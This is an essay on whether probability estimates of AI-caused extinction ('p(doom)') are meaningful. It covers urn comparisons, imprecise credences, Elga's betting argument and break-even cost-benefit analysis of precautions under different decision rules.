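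Nobody would be left to collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. One solution is for the pessimist to take $100 now and repay more in ten years if humanity is still here. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance in that time, and doesn't otherwise care when they have the money, should agree to repay up to about $111. But most people do care, and ordinary interest of about 1% a year would produce about the same figure.

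Ramsey thought we are betting all the time. When we go to the station, for example, we are betting that a train will run. That's true, but most of these bets reveal little about how likely we think the outcome is. If the walk takes ten minutes and the train would save you an hour, you should go as long as the train has more than a 1 in 6 chance of running. Somebody who sees you set off learns that your credence is above 1 in 6, but can't tell whether it is 20% or 99%.

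### The urn test

Comparisons avoid the problem of collecting the winnings from a bet on extinction. Someone who refuses to give a number can still be asked whether AI extinction this century is more or less likely than blindly drawing the one marked ball from an urn of a hundred, and then from an urn of a million. Someone who answers "less likely" to the first question and "more likely" to the second has placed the risk between 0.0001% and 1%. The next question could be about an urn of ten thousand. Five well-chosen questions are enough to find any credence above one in a million to within a factor of two.

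The podcaster Liron Shapira tried something similar in the debate *Is P(Doom) Meaningful* with Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani, who host a podcast influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper. Shapira asked whether the chance of humanity dying out or returning to caves within a century, from any cause, was above one in a million. Masrani replied, "Numbers are meaningless." Shapira then asked whether the coming century felt like a solid bridge or a rickety one. Masrani accepted "solid", and had already grouped AI doom with the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse.

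Masrani plainly has a view about how likely AI extinction is, since someone who thought the chance might be one in ten wouldn't have chosen those comparisons. Masrani is also happy to rate the strength of beliefs on a scale of one to ten, but objects to calling the rating a probability, because people then compare a hunch about AI with a figure that geologists got by counting volcanic eruptions. Chugg added that if one analyst gives nuclear war a 1 in 10 chance and another 1 in 50, they will end up arguing about weapons and incentives anyway, so they may as well skip the numbers.

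Chugg is right that the arguments matter more than the number. But a ten-point scale makes the confusion worse, because a 2 has no agreed meaning and some listeners will take it for 20%. A comparison to drawing balls from an urn is easier to understand.

The urn test still doesn't force anyone to have a single number. At some point a person may honestly say, "I can't tell which is more likely." A Bayesian might take this to mean that they think extinction and the draw are equally likely, which we can test by marking more balls. Someone who thinks extinction is as likely as drawing the one marked ball from a hundred should find the draw more likely once we mark a second ball. If they still can't say when there are two marked balls, or five, they didn't think the chances were equal.

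### Shapira's charge

Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, has a harsher explanation for why people refuse. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode about Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, Shapira accuses them of "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology".

This is unfair to Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't object to probabilities for one-off events in general. It better describes someone who calls such probabilities meaningless and then calls extinction wildly improbable. But even a complete refusal to give one number needn't come from ignorance of Bayesian reasoning. The philosophers Isaac Levi, Richard Jeffrey and James Joyce all worked within the Bayesian tradition and thought that a rational person may lack a precise credence.

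Scott Alexander makes a more careful case for numbers in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that giving a probability does not imply knowing a lot about the subject, although many people think it does. His three examples are a fair coin, a coin biased in an unknown direction, and an unknown process whose outcomes somebody has sorted into "heads" and "tails" without telling you how. You should give heads 50% in each case, though you know much more about the fair coin than about the unknown process. The number describes the balance between the outcomes, and people can ask separately how much you know.

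The difference also shows up when new evidence arrives. If you are certain a coin is fair, you should still give heads 50% on the next toss after ten heads in a row. If you started out thinking every degree of bias was equally likely, you should now give heads 11/12, or about 92%. A precise credence can therefore reflect weak evidence, so refusers have to argue that when the evidence is weak enough, it doesn't support any particular starting number.

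### Odds that nobody can calculate

Two economists made that argument in 1921, before Ramsey and de Finetti had published anything on the subject. *De Finetti on Uncertainty* describes how one of them, Frank Knight, separated risk from uncertainty. We face a risk when we can calculate the chances, either from symmetry, as with dice, or from records of many similar cases, as with house fires. When we can do neither, we face uncertainty and have to estimate from judgement, and Knight didn't think these estimates were probabilities in the proper sense.

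Knight's main example was insurance. A company that insures thousands of houses can predict its losses fairly well. But Lloyd's of London also insured businesses against a royal coronation not taking place on time, and Knight thought the price of that insurance was close to pure guesswork. A follower of de Finetti would answer that Lloyd's named a price, so it must have had a probability. But the price shows only that Lloyd's thought the risk was lower than the price implied, not that it would have bought the same policy from someone else for slightly less.

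The other economist, John Maynard Keynes, thought a probability is a logical relation between a conclusion and the evidence for it. This relation often has no numerical value, and sometimes we can't even say which of two probabilities is larger. If the barometer is high but the clouds are black, Keynes saw no need to decide whether rain is more likely than no rain, less likely, or equally likely. He later wrote that for questions such as the price of copper in twenty years, there is "no scientific basis on which to form any calculable probability whatever".

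Ramsey objected that he couldn't perceive the logical relations Keynes described, and suspected that other people couldn't either, since they agreed so little about them. This is a serious problem for Keynes's theory, but it gives little support to anyone who wants a number for AI extinction, because people who refuse to give one are complaining about the same lack of agreement. According to *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, de Finetti was less strict than his reputation suggests. He thought everyone could have their own probability for any event, but he allowed that Knight's distinction matters when sensible people disagree about the probability.

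In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg showed that people treat known and unknown odds differently. Suppose one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. You win $100 if you draw the colour you bet on. Most people don't mind which colour they bet on, but with either colour they would rather draw from the first urn.

No single credence can explain this. Someone who prefers the first urn when betting on red seems to give red less than a 50% chance in the second urn. If they also prefer the first urn when betting on black, they seem to give black less than 50% too, yet the two chances have to add up to 100%. A cautious person whose credence in each colour ranges from 30% to 70% would choose the first urn both times.

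Ellsberg found that some people kept to their choice even after thinking about the conflict, including people who knew decision theory well. Experiments on insurance have similarly found higher premiums when the probability of a loss is unclear. These results make it doubtful that everybody already has a precise credence for everything, but they can't show whether a perfectly rational person would.

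### A range from 0.01% to 10%

An imprecise credence is a belief state that philosophers represent with a range or set of probabilities. Elga (2010) argues against the idea in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, but gives a good example of its appeal. A stranger in the street takes three things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. It would be strange to insist that the probability of the next thing being toothpaste is 54%, or 18%, and being able to think faster wouldn't help, because the evidence is so unspecific. It seems more honest to give a range, such as 10% to 80%. In Joyce's version of the view, the set contains every credence that the evidence doesn't rule out.

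A person who refuses to give a number for AI extinction this century might have a range of credences, from 0.01% to 10%. We can think of the range as a committee whose members each have a precise credence within it. The person believes only what all the members agree on. The table shows how this person and two people who each have a single credence would answer some urn questions.

| Is extinction more likely than drawing the marked ball from an urn of... | Credence of 0.1% | Range of 0.01% to 10% | Credence of 50% |
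|---|---|---|---|
| 5 balls? | No | No | Yes |
| 100 balls? | No | Can't say | Yes |
| 5,000 balls? | Yes | Can't say | Yes |
| 1 million balls? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A range of 0.01% to 10% is different from a small credence such as 0.1%, because only the person who gives 0.1% is sure that the risk is below 1%. Taking the middle of the range as the person's real credence doesn't settle the number, because the middle depends on the scale. It is about 5% on an ordinary scale and about 0.3% on a scale where each step multiplies the risk by ten, which suits probabilities this spread out.

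New evidence moves the whole range. Suppose an AI system does something that is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it isn't. When each committee member applies Bayes' theorem, the bottom of the range rises from 0.01% to 0.1% and the top from 10% to about 53%. The person should be far more worried than before, but they are no closer to a single number, because the odds at the top are still about 1,100 times the odds at the bottom.

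If someone who refuses to give a number claims to know nothing at all, their range includes every probability between 0 and 100%, and no evidence can change it. However strong the evidence, some of the starting probabilities are close enough to zero to stay near it. Learning about the risk therefore requires starting with a narrower range.

### Suspending judgement

Some people who refuse to give a number may prefer to say that they have suspended judgement, which means taking no view on whether a claim is true. The philosopher Jane Friedman treats this as an attitude towards a question rather than just a lack of belief. A juror waiting for the evidence has suspended judgement, but someone who has never heard of AI extinction simply has no belief about it.

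In *Rational Agnosticism and Degrees of Belief* (2013), Friedman argued that suspending judgement isn't the same as having a middling credence. Suppose you have no evidence about ten unrelated claims, so you suspend judgement on each and give each a 50% chance. You have no evidence about whether all ten are true either, so it seems reasonable to suspend judgement on that too. But your credence that all ten are true has to be 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. If suspension can go with both 50% and 0.1%, it can't be the same thing as either. One could reply that at 0.1% you should believe that the ten claims aren't all true, rather than suspend judgement. Even so, if someone has suspended judgement about AI extinction, we can't tell from that how strongly they expect it.

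Alan Hájek, whose work on one-off events Cosmos Institute cited, distinguishes a vague probability from a missing one. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a person who has no idea whether a complicated formula is a truth of logic might reasonably have no level of confidence in it. A person with no level of confidence about AI extinction couldn't answer any of the urn questions. But if 999,999 of the million balls were marked, nearly everyone would say that drawing a marked ball is more likely than AI extinction, so they have at least a range of probabilities for it.

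People who hear "I take no view" often translate it into a number, usually a very small one or 50%. It can't mean a very small one, because a person who suspends judgement about whether AI will kill everyone also suspends judgement about whether it won't. If suspending judgement meant having a small credence, they would have a small credence in both, but the two credences have to add up to 100%.

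Alexander says that someone with "zero knowledge" of whether AI could destroy the world should give it a 50% probability. Chugg and Masrani attacked this idea in their episode *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*. One difficulty is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. AI might kill everyone before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, or not this century. A person who knew nothing would have as much reason to give each of these a third as to give extinction 50%, and thirds would make extinction 67% likely.

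Alexander doesn't think anybody's credence should be 50%, because we all know some relevant facts, for example that most technologies haven't destroyed the world. Most refusers would agree, but would add that these facts still leave a wide range of plausible probabilities.

### Elga's two bets

Elga thinks a perfectly rational person always has precise credences, because there is no good account of how to act on a range. Let H be any claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone offers you Bet A and, as soon as you have decided whether to take it, Bet B.

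| | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | You lose $10 | You win $15 |
| Bet B | You win $15 | You lose $10 |
| Both bets | You gain $5 | You gain $5 |

You know from the start that both bets are coming, you care only about money, and you learn nothing about H in between. If your credence in H is p, the expected values are:

Bet A: 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p

Bet B: 15p − 10(1 − p) = 25p − 10

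Bet A is worth taking if p is below 60%, and Bet B if p is above 40%. Every number is below 60% or above 40%, so anyone with a single credence will take at least one of the bets. But suppose your credence in H is the range from 10% to 80%. Bet A looks good at the bottom of the range and bad at the top, so it seems reasonable to decline it. Bet B looks bad at the bottom and good at the top, so it seems reasonable to decline that too. If you decline both, you miss the $5 you were certain to gain by taking both.

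These bets are no problem for someone with a range of 0.01% to 10%, since every credence in that range favours Bet A. But Elga points out that for any range, some pair of bets does cause the problem. For example, one bet could lose $980 if H is true and win $20 if it is false, which makes it worth taking if the probability of H is below 2%. The other could win $990 if H is true and lose $10 if it is false, which makes it worth taking if the probability is above 1%. Someone whose range is 0.01% to 10% may decline both and miss the $10 that taking both would guarantee.

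### Replies to Elga

Levi accepted that a rational person may decline both bets. He saw them as two separate decisions, and thought a person need not use the same probability in both. Teddy Seidenfeld took a similar view. When he heard that General George Marshall defined a coward as someone who wouldn't take either side of a bet at certain odds, he replied that he was sure cowards could be rational. Elga admits he has no further argument against this, and just asks us to imagine a person who cares only about money and knowingly passes up a free $5. Most readers will probably think this person has made a mistake.

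Another reply is to bet using the midpoint of the range. The person with a range of 10% to 80% would then pay at most $45 for a $100 ticket on H. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence is too vague to support a precise probability, it's odd for it to support a precise price.

It might be enough for the person to make a plan, such as "If I decline Bet A, I'll take Bet B." Elga objects by imagining Sally considering Bet B in two situations. In one, she has just declined Bet A, and in the other, she was never offered it. Her beliefs and Bet B's possible payoffs are the same in both situations, so Elga thinks declining Bet B must be equally reasonable in both. Elga also thinks a rule against breaking plans makes no more sense than a rule against breaking mirrors if Sally doesn't mind breaking plans.

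It isn't obvious that Elga is right about this. Someone who knows that both bets are coming can choose from the start to take both, only A, only B, or neither. Taking neither is worse than taking both whatever happens, and making a plan and sticking to it is a normal way to avoid that result.

The most successful reply is to judge each choice by its worst expected value anywhere in the range. Suppose Sally's range is 10% to 80% and she has already taken Bet A. Adding Bet B then guarantees her $5, so she will take it. If she has declined Bet A, she will also decline Bet B, because it loses $7.50 on average at the bottom of her range. She can see this in advance, so she takes Bet A and then Bet B. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the argument fails against this rule.

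Strangely, though, people who follow the rule will sometimes pay to avoid learning something. Suppose a bet wins you $15 if a fair coin has landed heads and loses you $10 if it has landed tails. The bet is worth $2.50 on average, so you want to take it. Now a friend offers to tell you whether the coin "matches" H, meaning that it landed heads and H is true, or tails and H is false. Your range for H is 10% to 80%. If your friend says they match, your range for heads becomes 10% to 80%. If they don't match, it becomes 20% to 90%. Either way, the bet now loses money on average at the low end of your range, so you would decline it. Knowing this, you should be willing to pay your friend almost $2.50 not to tell you.

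Philosophers haven't settled the matter. In *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, Chandler argues that Elga hasn't established his claim. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Grilo (2026) agreed with Elga's conclusion and recommended his paper to the effective altruism community.

People who refuse to give a number wouldn't lose much if Elga were right. He claims that a perfectly rational person would have precise credences, not that ordinary people already do. He also allows that the same evidence might permit more than one precise credence, in which case two perfectly rational people could look at everything we know about AI and arrive at 0.01% and 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all of this without changing their view of policy.

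### What the range has to include

Refusing to give a number is therefore a coherent position for someone who accepts a range, but they need evidence for where the range ends. They can leave out 10% only if they have evidence that the risk is lower, which someone who states a small probability also needs, and they can leave out 0.01% only if they have evidence that it is higher. A critic who says that nobody has good enough grounds to choose between 12% and 0.1% has included both numbers in their own range.

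This critic can't call Hubinger's 10% absurd, since they haven't been able to rule it out. They can't call 0.1% absurd either, which will be uncomfortable for anyone who refuses to give a number but thinks the danger is obviously serious.

The easiest way to find out whether someone really has a wide range of probabilities in mind is to ask how high the probability could be. If they are sure that extinction is less likely than drawing one marked ball from a thousand, they have stated a small probability and need to justify it. Masrani can consistently refuse to give a number, but can't then treat AI extinction like the Rapture without accepting that the Rapture might also have a 10% chance of happening.

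## What each statement implies for policy

Whether someone says 0.01%, says 10% or refuses to give a number matters to a government only if it changes what the government should do. The cost and effectiveness of a precaution against AI extinction can matter as much as the probability. A precaution might cost very little or a large part of the world's income, and it might work well, hardly work, or backfire.

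### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability of disaster if nobody takes the precaution, L the loss if the disaster happens, C the cost of the precaution, and r the share of the risk it removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected loss is C + (1 − r)pL. The precaution is therefore worth its cost if rpL is greater than C, which happens when p is above the break-even probability:

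p* = C / (rL)

Take a precaution that costs $12 trillion, about a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and removes 10% of the risk. If extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and we value each life at $1 million, the loss is $8.2 quadrillion (8,200 trillion), and the break-even probability is:

12 trillion / (0.1 × 8,200 trillion) ≈ 1.5%

These figures are illustrations, as are those in the table.

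| Cost | Share of the risk removed | Break-even at $1 million a life | Break-even at $10 million a life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 trillion | 1% | 15% | 1.5% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| $12 trillion | 50% | 0.29% | 0.03% |
| $1 billion | 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.0012% |

American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. A figure for the whole world would probably be lower, since poorer countries can't spend as much to prevent a death. The choice of figure can reverse a decision. At $1 million a life, someone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% should reject the $12 trillion precaution if it removes 10% of the risk, but at $10 million they should support it. The last row shows that even someone who puts the risk at 0.01% may have reason to pay for a modest research programme.

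People seldom calculate a break-even probability before deciding how to feel about a risk estimate. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, which is ten times the break-even probability in the main example. Narayanan and Kapoor tell this story in their essay at AI as Normal Technology, and accept that by this kind of reasoning even a 1% risk would lead governments to consider stopping AI development. They see this as a reason to keep such poorly supported numbers out of policy.

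They also object to counting everyone who might ever be born as part of the loss. If this makes L a million times larger, the break-even probability in the main example falls to about 1.5 in 100 million, and almost any precaution looks worthwhile. The examples here count only people alive today.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, such as a fall from 10% to 9.9%, but that requires a risk of at least 0.1% to begin with. If mathematicians instead remove a thousandth of the existing risk, the expected number of lives saved is 820,000 when the risk is 10%, and only 820 when it is 0.01%.

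A precaution that passes the break-even test may still not be the best use of the money. A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000. A precaution that breaks even at $1 million a life costs 200 times as much per expected life saved. Those charities couldn't usefully spend $12 trillion, but they could probably make good use of another $1 billion.

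### How much to spend, and how much risk to accept

Two economic models are attempts to work out in more detail what a given probability implies. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than American GDP per person, about $85,000. In the main version of the model, with a 1% risk of extinction, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years on reducing that risk.

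This result seems to be a mistake. Jones assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. By the formula above, that spending breaks even when the risk is $85,000 / (0.25 × $10 million), or 3.4%. The first dollars do more good than later ones, but they still break even only at a risk of about 2.5%. So if the risk is 1%, the right amount to spend is nothing. The March 2025 draft appears to measure income in ten-year periods and the value of a life in single years, which makes lives count for ten times too much. More effective spending, or some concern for future generations, could still justify a large budget. Jones also says that spending nothing is right when the risk is low and the money would do little to reduce it.

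Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would accept for faster growth. In their model, the economy grows by 1.75% a year without an AI takeover. If AI takes over and its goals match ours, the economy grows by 30% a year, and if its goals don't match ours, everyone dies at once. The planner discounts future welfare by 3% a year.

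The extinction risk that the planner accepts depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption is worth the same, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45%. In the version that Growiec and Prettner prefer, extra consumption loses value faster, so there is a limit to how much good it can do, and the planner accepts a risk of only up to 0.28%. If it loses value faster still, the highest acceptable risk is about 0.001%.

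Their preferred answer also depends on an assumption, implied by their results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the level at which life would be worth no more than death. If average consumption is $47,000 a year, that level is $1 a year. On this assumption, people already have 99.5% of the greatest welfare that consumption could ever bring, so they have almost nothing to gain from faster growth. If the level is instead $1,000 a year, the same equations give a maximum risk of about 9%.

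These limits apply to the risk of extinction if AI takes over. Someone who gives AI takeover a 10% chance and extinction a 0.1% chance overall thinks extinction is 1% likely if AI takes over, which is above the 0.28% limit. Growiec and Prettner overlook the difference between these two extinction risks when they write that, even on LeCun's estimate, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid the risk. That calculation assumes a risk of about 2% after a takeover, but in their scenario for LeCun's view, the chance of a takeover is only 0.5%.

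### What inaction reveals

A minister might vote against the $12 trillion precaution and refuse to say how likely extinction is. The vote may seem to show that the minister puts the risk at 1.5% or less, on the assumption that anyone with a higher estimate would have supported the precaution.

The reply works only if the minister maximises expected value and accepts the other figures. If the minister disputes only the estimate of how well the precaution would work, a vote against it shows only that p × r is below C/L, which is about 0.15%. A minister who puts the risk at 10% but expects the precaution to remove only a hundredth of it should vote against it, because p × r is then 0.1%.

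The same problem arises with the heads of AI companies. Growiec and Prettner observe that several of them have given p(doom) figures of about 10% to 25% and carried on building AI, and suggest that these people may be unusually willing to take risks or feel that competition leaves them no choice. A company that stops while its rivals continue removes very little of the risk, so its break-even probability could be far above 25%. This doesn't show that the company is right to continue, but it means we can't infer from its behaviour that its head's real estimate is lower than the stated one.

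We also can't safely infer that people think AI extinction is likely because they act on the risk. Gowers joined the scientific advisory panel of the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up in September 2026. Gowers says he joined because he didn't know how worried he ought to be and the stakes were so high.

### Deciding with a range

A person whose credence ranges from 0.01% to 10% can't say whether it is above or below a break-even probability of 1.5%, because the range includes numbers on both sides. The table shows the expected losses at each end of the range for the precaution that costs $12 trillion and removes 10% of the risk.

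| | If the risk is 0.01% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $0.8 trillion | $820 trillion |
| Expected loss with it, including its cost | $12.7 trillion | $750 trillion |
| Better choice | No precaution, by $11.9 trillion | Precaution, by $70 trillion |

One rule, maximin, picks the option whose highest expected loss anywhere in the range is smallest. That loss is $820 trillion without the precaution and $750 trillion with it, so maximin favours the precaution. In this example, only the top of the range matters. Someone who sincerely says "nobody knows anything about this" has a range that reaches 100%. Under maximin, they should therefore accept far more expensive precautions than someone who says 10%, which few people who refuse to give a number would welcome.

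Minimax regret chooses the option that could turn out worse than the alternative by the smallest amount. Taking the precaution could turn out worse by up to $11.9 trillion, and not taking it by up to $70 trillion, so this rule also favours the precaution. With only two options and a known r, minimax regret gives the same answer as using the midpoint of the range, here about 5%. It can therefore disagree with maximin. If the range ran from 0.01% to 2%, maximin would still favour the precaution, but minimax regret would reject it because the midpoint, about 1%, would be too low to justify it.

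A permissive rule allows any option that is best for at least one probability in the range. Here it allows a minister to vote either for or against the precaution. The minister can vote against it without believing that the risk is below 1.5%, so a vote against it isn't evidence of where in the range the true risk lies. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't determine how to vote. Two ministers with the same range could vote in opposite ways, and neither could say that the other had made a mistake.

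So far, we have applied all three rules as if we knew how well the precaution works. In a 2025 essay for the Knight Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we may not know whether a policy raises or lowers the risk. Their main example is nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for instance by requiring licences or banning the open release of models. They think this would make many applications rely on the same few models, so one flaw could affect them all. They also think only researchers at a few companies would have the access needed to study the most powerful systems.

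Suppose the precaution might remove 10% of the risk or might increase it by 5%. If the risk is 10%, the worst expected loss with the precaution is now $873 trillion, compared with $820 trillion without it, so maximin rules it out. Maximin rules out any costly policy that might increase the risk at all. Minimax regret still favors the precaution, because taking it could be at most $53 trillion worse than going without it, while going without it could be $70 trillion worse than taking it. If the precaution might increase the risk by 10%, minimax regret would rule it out too.

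So a person can oppose a restriction on AI while agreeing that the risk may be as high as 10%. But they have to argue that the restriction might backfire, and that argument needs evidence of its own.

### Whether ignorance is a reason to go ahead

The economist Tyler Cowen has made the best-known case for going ahead with AI because we know so little. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He thinks the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. He also warns that it is easier to imagine how everything could be destroyed than how it could hold together, so people who think about the future for a long time tend to become too pessimistic.

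Scott Alexander replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers have spotted a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, and nobody would find that reassuring.

Alexander objects to several ways of repairing Cowen's argument. One is to count extinction as just one of a hundred possible futures, which gives it a 1% chance. But we could also list a hundred things the aliens might want, from buying uranium to converting us to their religion, and making the list longer wouldn't make "they kill everyone" any less likely. Another is to assume that a danger isn't real until someone proves it. Alexander says doctors reasoned like this early in the Covid-19 pandemic,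 when they told people there was no evidence that the virus could spread between humans, even though there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

Alexander has a good reply to the claim that all scenarios are unlikely. Cowen calls extinction a "distant possibility", and Alexander, who put the risk at 33%, asks whether that means 33%, 5% or 1%. If Cowen means a very small number, he has stated a small probability, which the claim that "no one can foresee those futures" can't support. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* argues similarly that radical uncertainty should make optimists more pessimistic as well as pessimists more optimistic.

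But Cowen has a second argument, which doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. He imagines someone asking whether he would board a plane if he had no idea whether it could land safely. He answers that we are already in the air. Most of his readers grew up in a long period of American dominance and slow technological change, and he argues that this period is ending anyway, so we can't choose to stay in it. If we give up AI, we will still face radical uncertainty, and we may "get nothing in return for our trouble". He adds that AI might help with other threats to humanity, and that if America waits, China may build it first.

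Cowen argues that halting AI removes less risk than it seems to, because a halt leaves other dangers in place or makes them worse. That could be true even if the risk from AI is 10%. But his argument depends on several predictions about the next few decades, including that America and China won't reach an agreement. Cowen also says nobody can foresee even the medium-term effects of a new technology, so he can't be very confident about these predictions either. His argument also applies much better to a halt than to safety research, which he supports and has helped to fund.

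### Policies that help anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments can avoid much of this dispute. They recommend policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". We can add this to the formula by letting B be the benefits a policy brings even if AI was never going to kill everyone:

p* = (C − B) / (rL)

If B is at least as large as C, the break-even probability is zero or below. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01%, someone who says 10% and someone who won't give a number can then all support the policy, as long as it doesn't make extinction more likely.

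Their examples in the Knight Institute essay include early warning systems, rules that require companies to report accidents, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They hope that people with very different views of AI can agree on these. They also recommend, more cautiously, encouraging competition between AI companies, including through the open release of models. They admit that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, but think governments should be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly.

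A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay accepted that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether they shouldn't also help if the risk is high. Open release seems to fail that test. Nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have already downloaded, so it's doubtful that governments could change course. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the Knight Institute essay that policies should be at least harmless if the essay's main assumptions turn out to be wrong. By that standard, they should be more hesitant about open release than they are.

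The policies in the first group can also achieve only so much. Suppose they remove 5% of the risk. If the risk was 0.01%, hardly anyone would ask for more, but if it was 10%, it would fall only to 9.5%. A government that adopted every policy that pays for itself would still have to decide whether to do more, and that decision depends on the disputed probability.

### Who has to prove their case

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people who want restrictions must justify them to reasonable sceptics, whether the risk is high or low. They develop this principle in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight Institute, May 2026), which is mainly about people misusing AI. They accept that governments may sometimes act before there is clear evidence of harm, but think such action needs a stronger justification, and a stronger one still if it burdens people who aren't directly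 responsible for the harm or if a president imposes it by emergency order.

One of their examples of government overreach is from the 1990s, when the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually removed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Cowen takes a similar view of AI. According to EconTalk's *Tyler Cowen on the Risks and Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he thinks people who fear extinction need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to give the state more power.

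In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price puts the burden of proof on people who want to dismiss the risk of extinction. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Criminal courts put the burden of proof on the prosecution because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In an emergency room, missing a heart attack is worse than a false alarm, so doctors investigate many patients who turn out to be fine. Wrongly dismissing a real risk of extinction would be worse than either mistake, so Price thinks anyone who dismisses it must meet a very high standard.

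Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could damage the seals in its booster rockets, but managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a much stricter standard based on aviation, where roughly one flight in ten million ends in a serious accident.

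The two sides are partly talking about different policies. Price is mainly criticising an editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Talking about a risk takes few resources, so it is worth doing even if the risk is tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor are mainly objecting to restrictions on AI development, which could cost trillions. The formula supports a low probability threshold for discussion and a much higher one for restrictions. At one in ten million, with each life valued at $1 million, removing the risk completely would be worth $820 million. That would justify a good deal of research but not a halt to AI development.

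One objection to this reasoning is that it would let anyone stop anything by describing a big enough disaster. Price says the objection doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that AI researchers have given are "very far from tiny". But Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody has justified those probabilities. Price replies that governments often have to rely on rough expert judgements, and that doing nothing is just one of the options. That's true, but a government would still need a way to decide which experts to believe when their estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

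Narayanan and Kapoor's principle overlooks that reasonable people can reject being exposed to a risk of death from someone else's product, just as they can reject a restriction that rests on a doubtful estimate. A company that releases a dangerous model puts people at risk without their consent. We expect a drug company to show that a new drug is safe enough before selling it, rather than expecting patients to prove that it will kill them. Whether to treat AI like a drug or like encryption software depends on rights as well as evidence, so no estimate of p can settle it.

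### The three statements under each rule

The table applies these rules to the precaution that costs $12 trillion and removes 10% of the risk, with a life valued at $1 million unless the row gives another value. The last row covers a different policy, such as an early warning system whose other benefits cover its cost. In the last column, the person leaves extinction out of the decision, though they may want to regulate AI for other reasons, as Ball and Marcus do.

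| Rule | Small probability (0.38%) | Refusal (range of 0.01% to 10%) | Category dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Reject | No answer | Reject |
| Expected value, with a life at $10 million | Adopt | No answer | Reject |
| Maximin | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| Minimax regret | Reject | Adopt | Reject |
| Permissive rule | Reject | Either | Reject |
| Supporters of a restriction must justify it | Reject | Reject | Reject |
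| Policy that pays for itself anyway | Adopt | Adopt | Adopt |

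## People who refuse a number and are still worried

Under maximin and minimax regret, a minister who refuses to give a number should adopt a $12 trillion precaution that a minister who puts the risk at 0.38% should reject. This result shouldn't seem odd, because people who refuse to give a number can still be worried. Some of the people most alarmed about AI dislike p(doom) as much as Narayanan and Kapoor do.

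### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's, which is roughly the title of his book with Soares. Some people on the forums where the term p(doom) spread assumed he had invented it and were surprised to hear him complain about it. He thinks people who want to compare views should ask each other what minimum policy would prevent extinction.

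In a 2008 essay, long before p(doom) became popular, Yudkowsky said people should usually not turn a feeling into something that looks like a numerical probability, because "numbers should come from numbers". Gold and Shendruk say much the same about Hubinger's 10%. Yudkowsky has also said that forcing intuitions into numerical odds may do violence to a person's mind, and that he avoids it himself.

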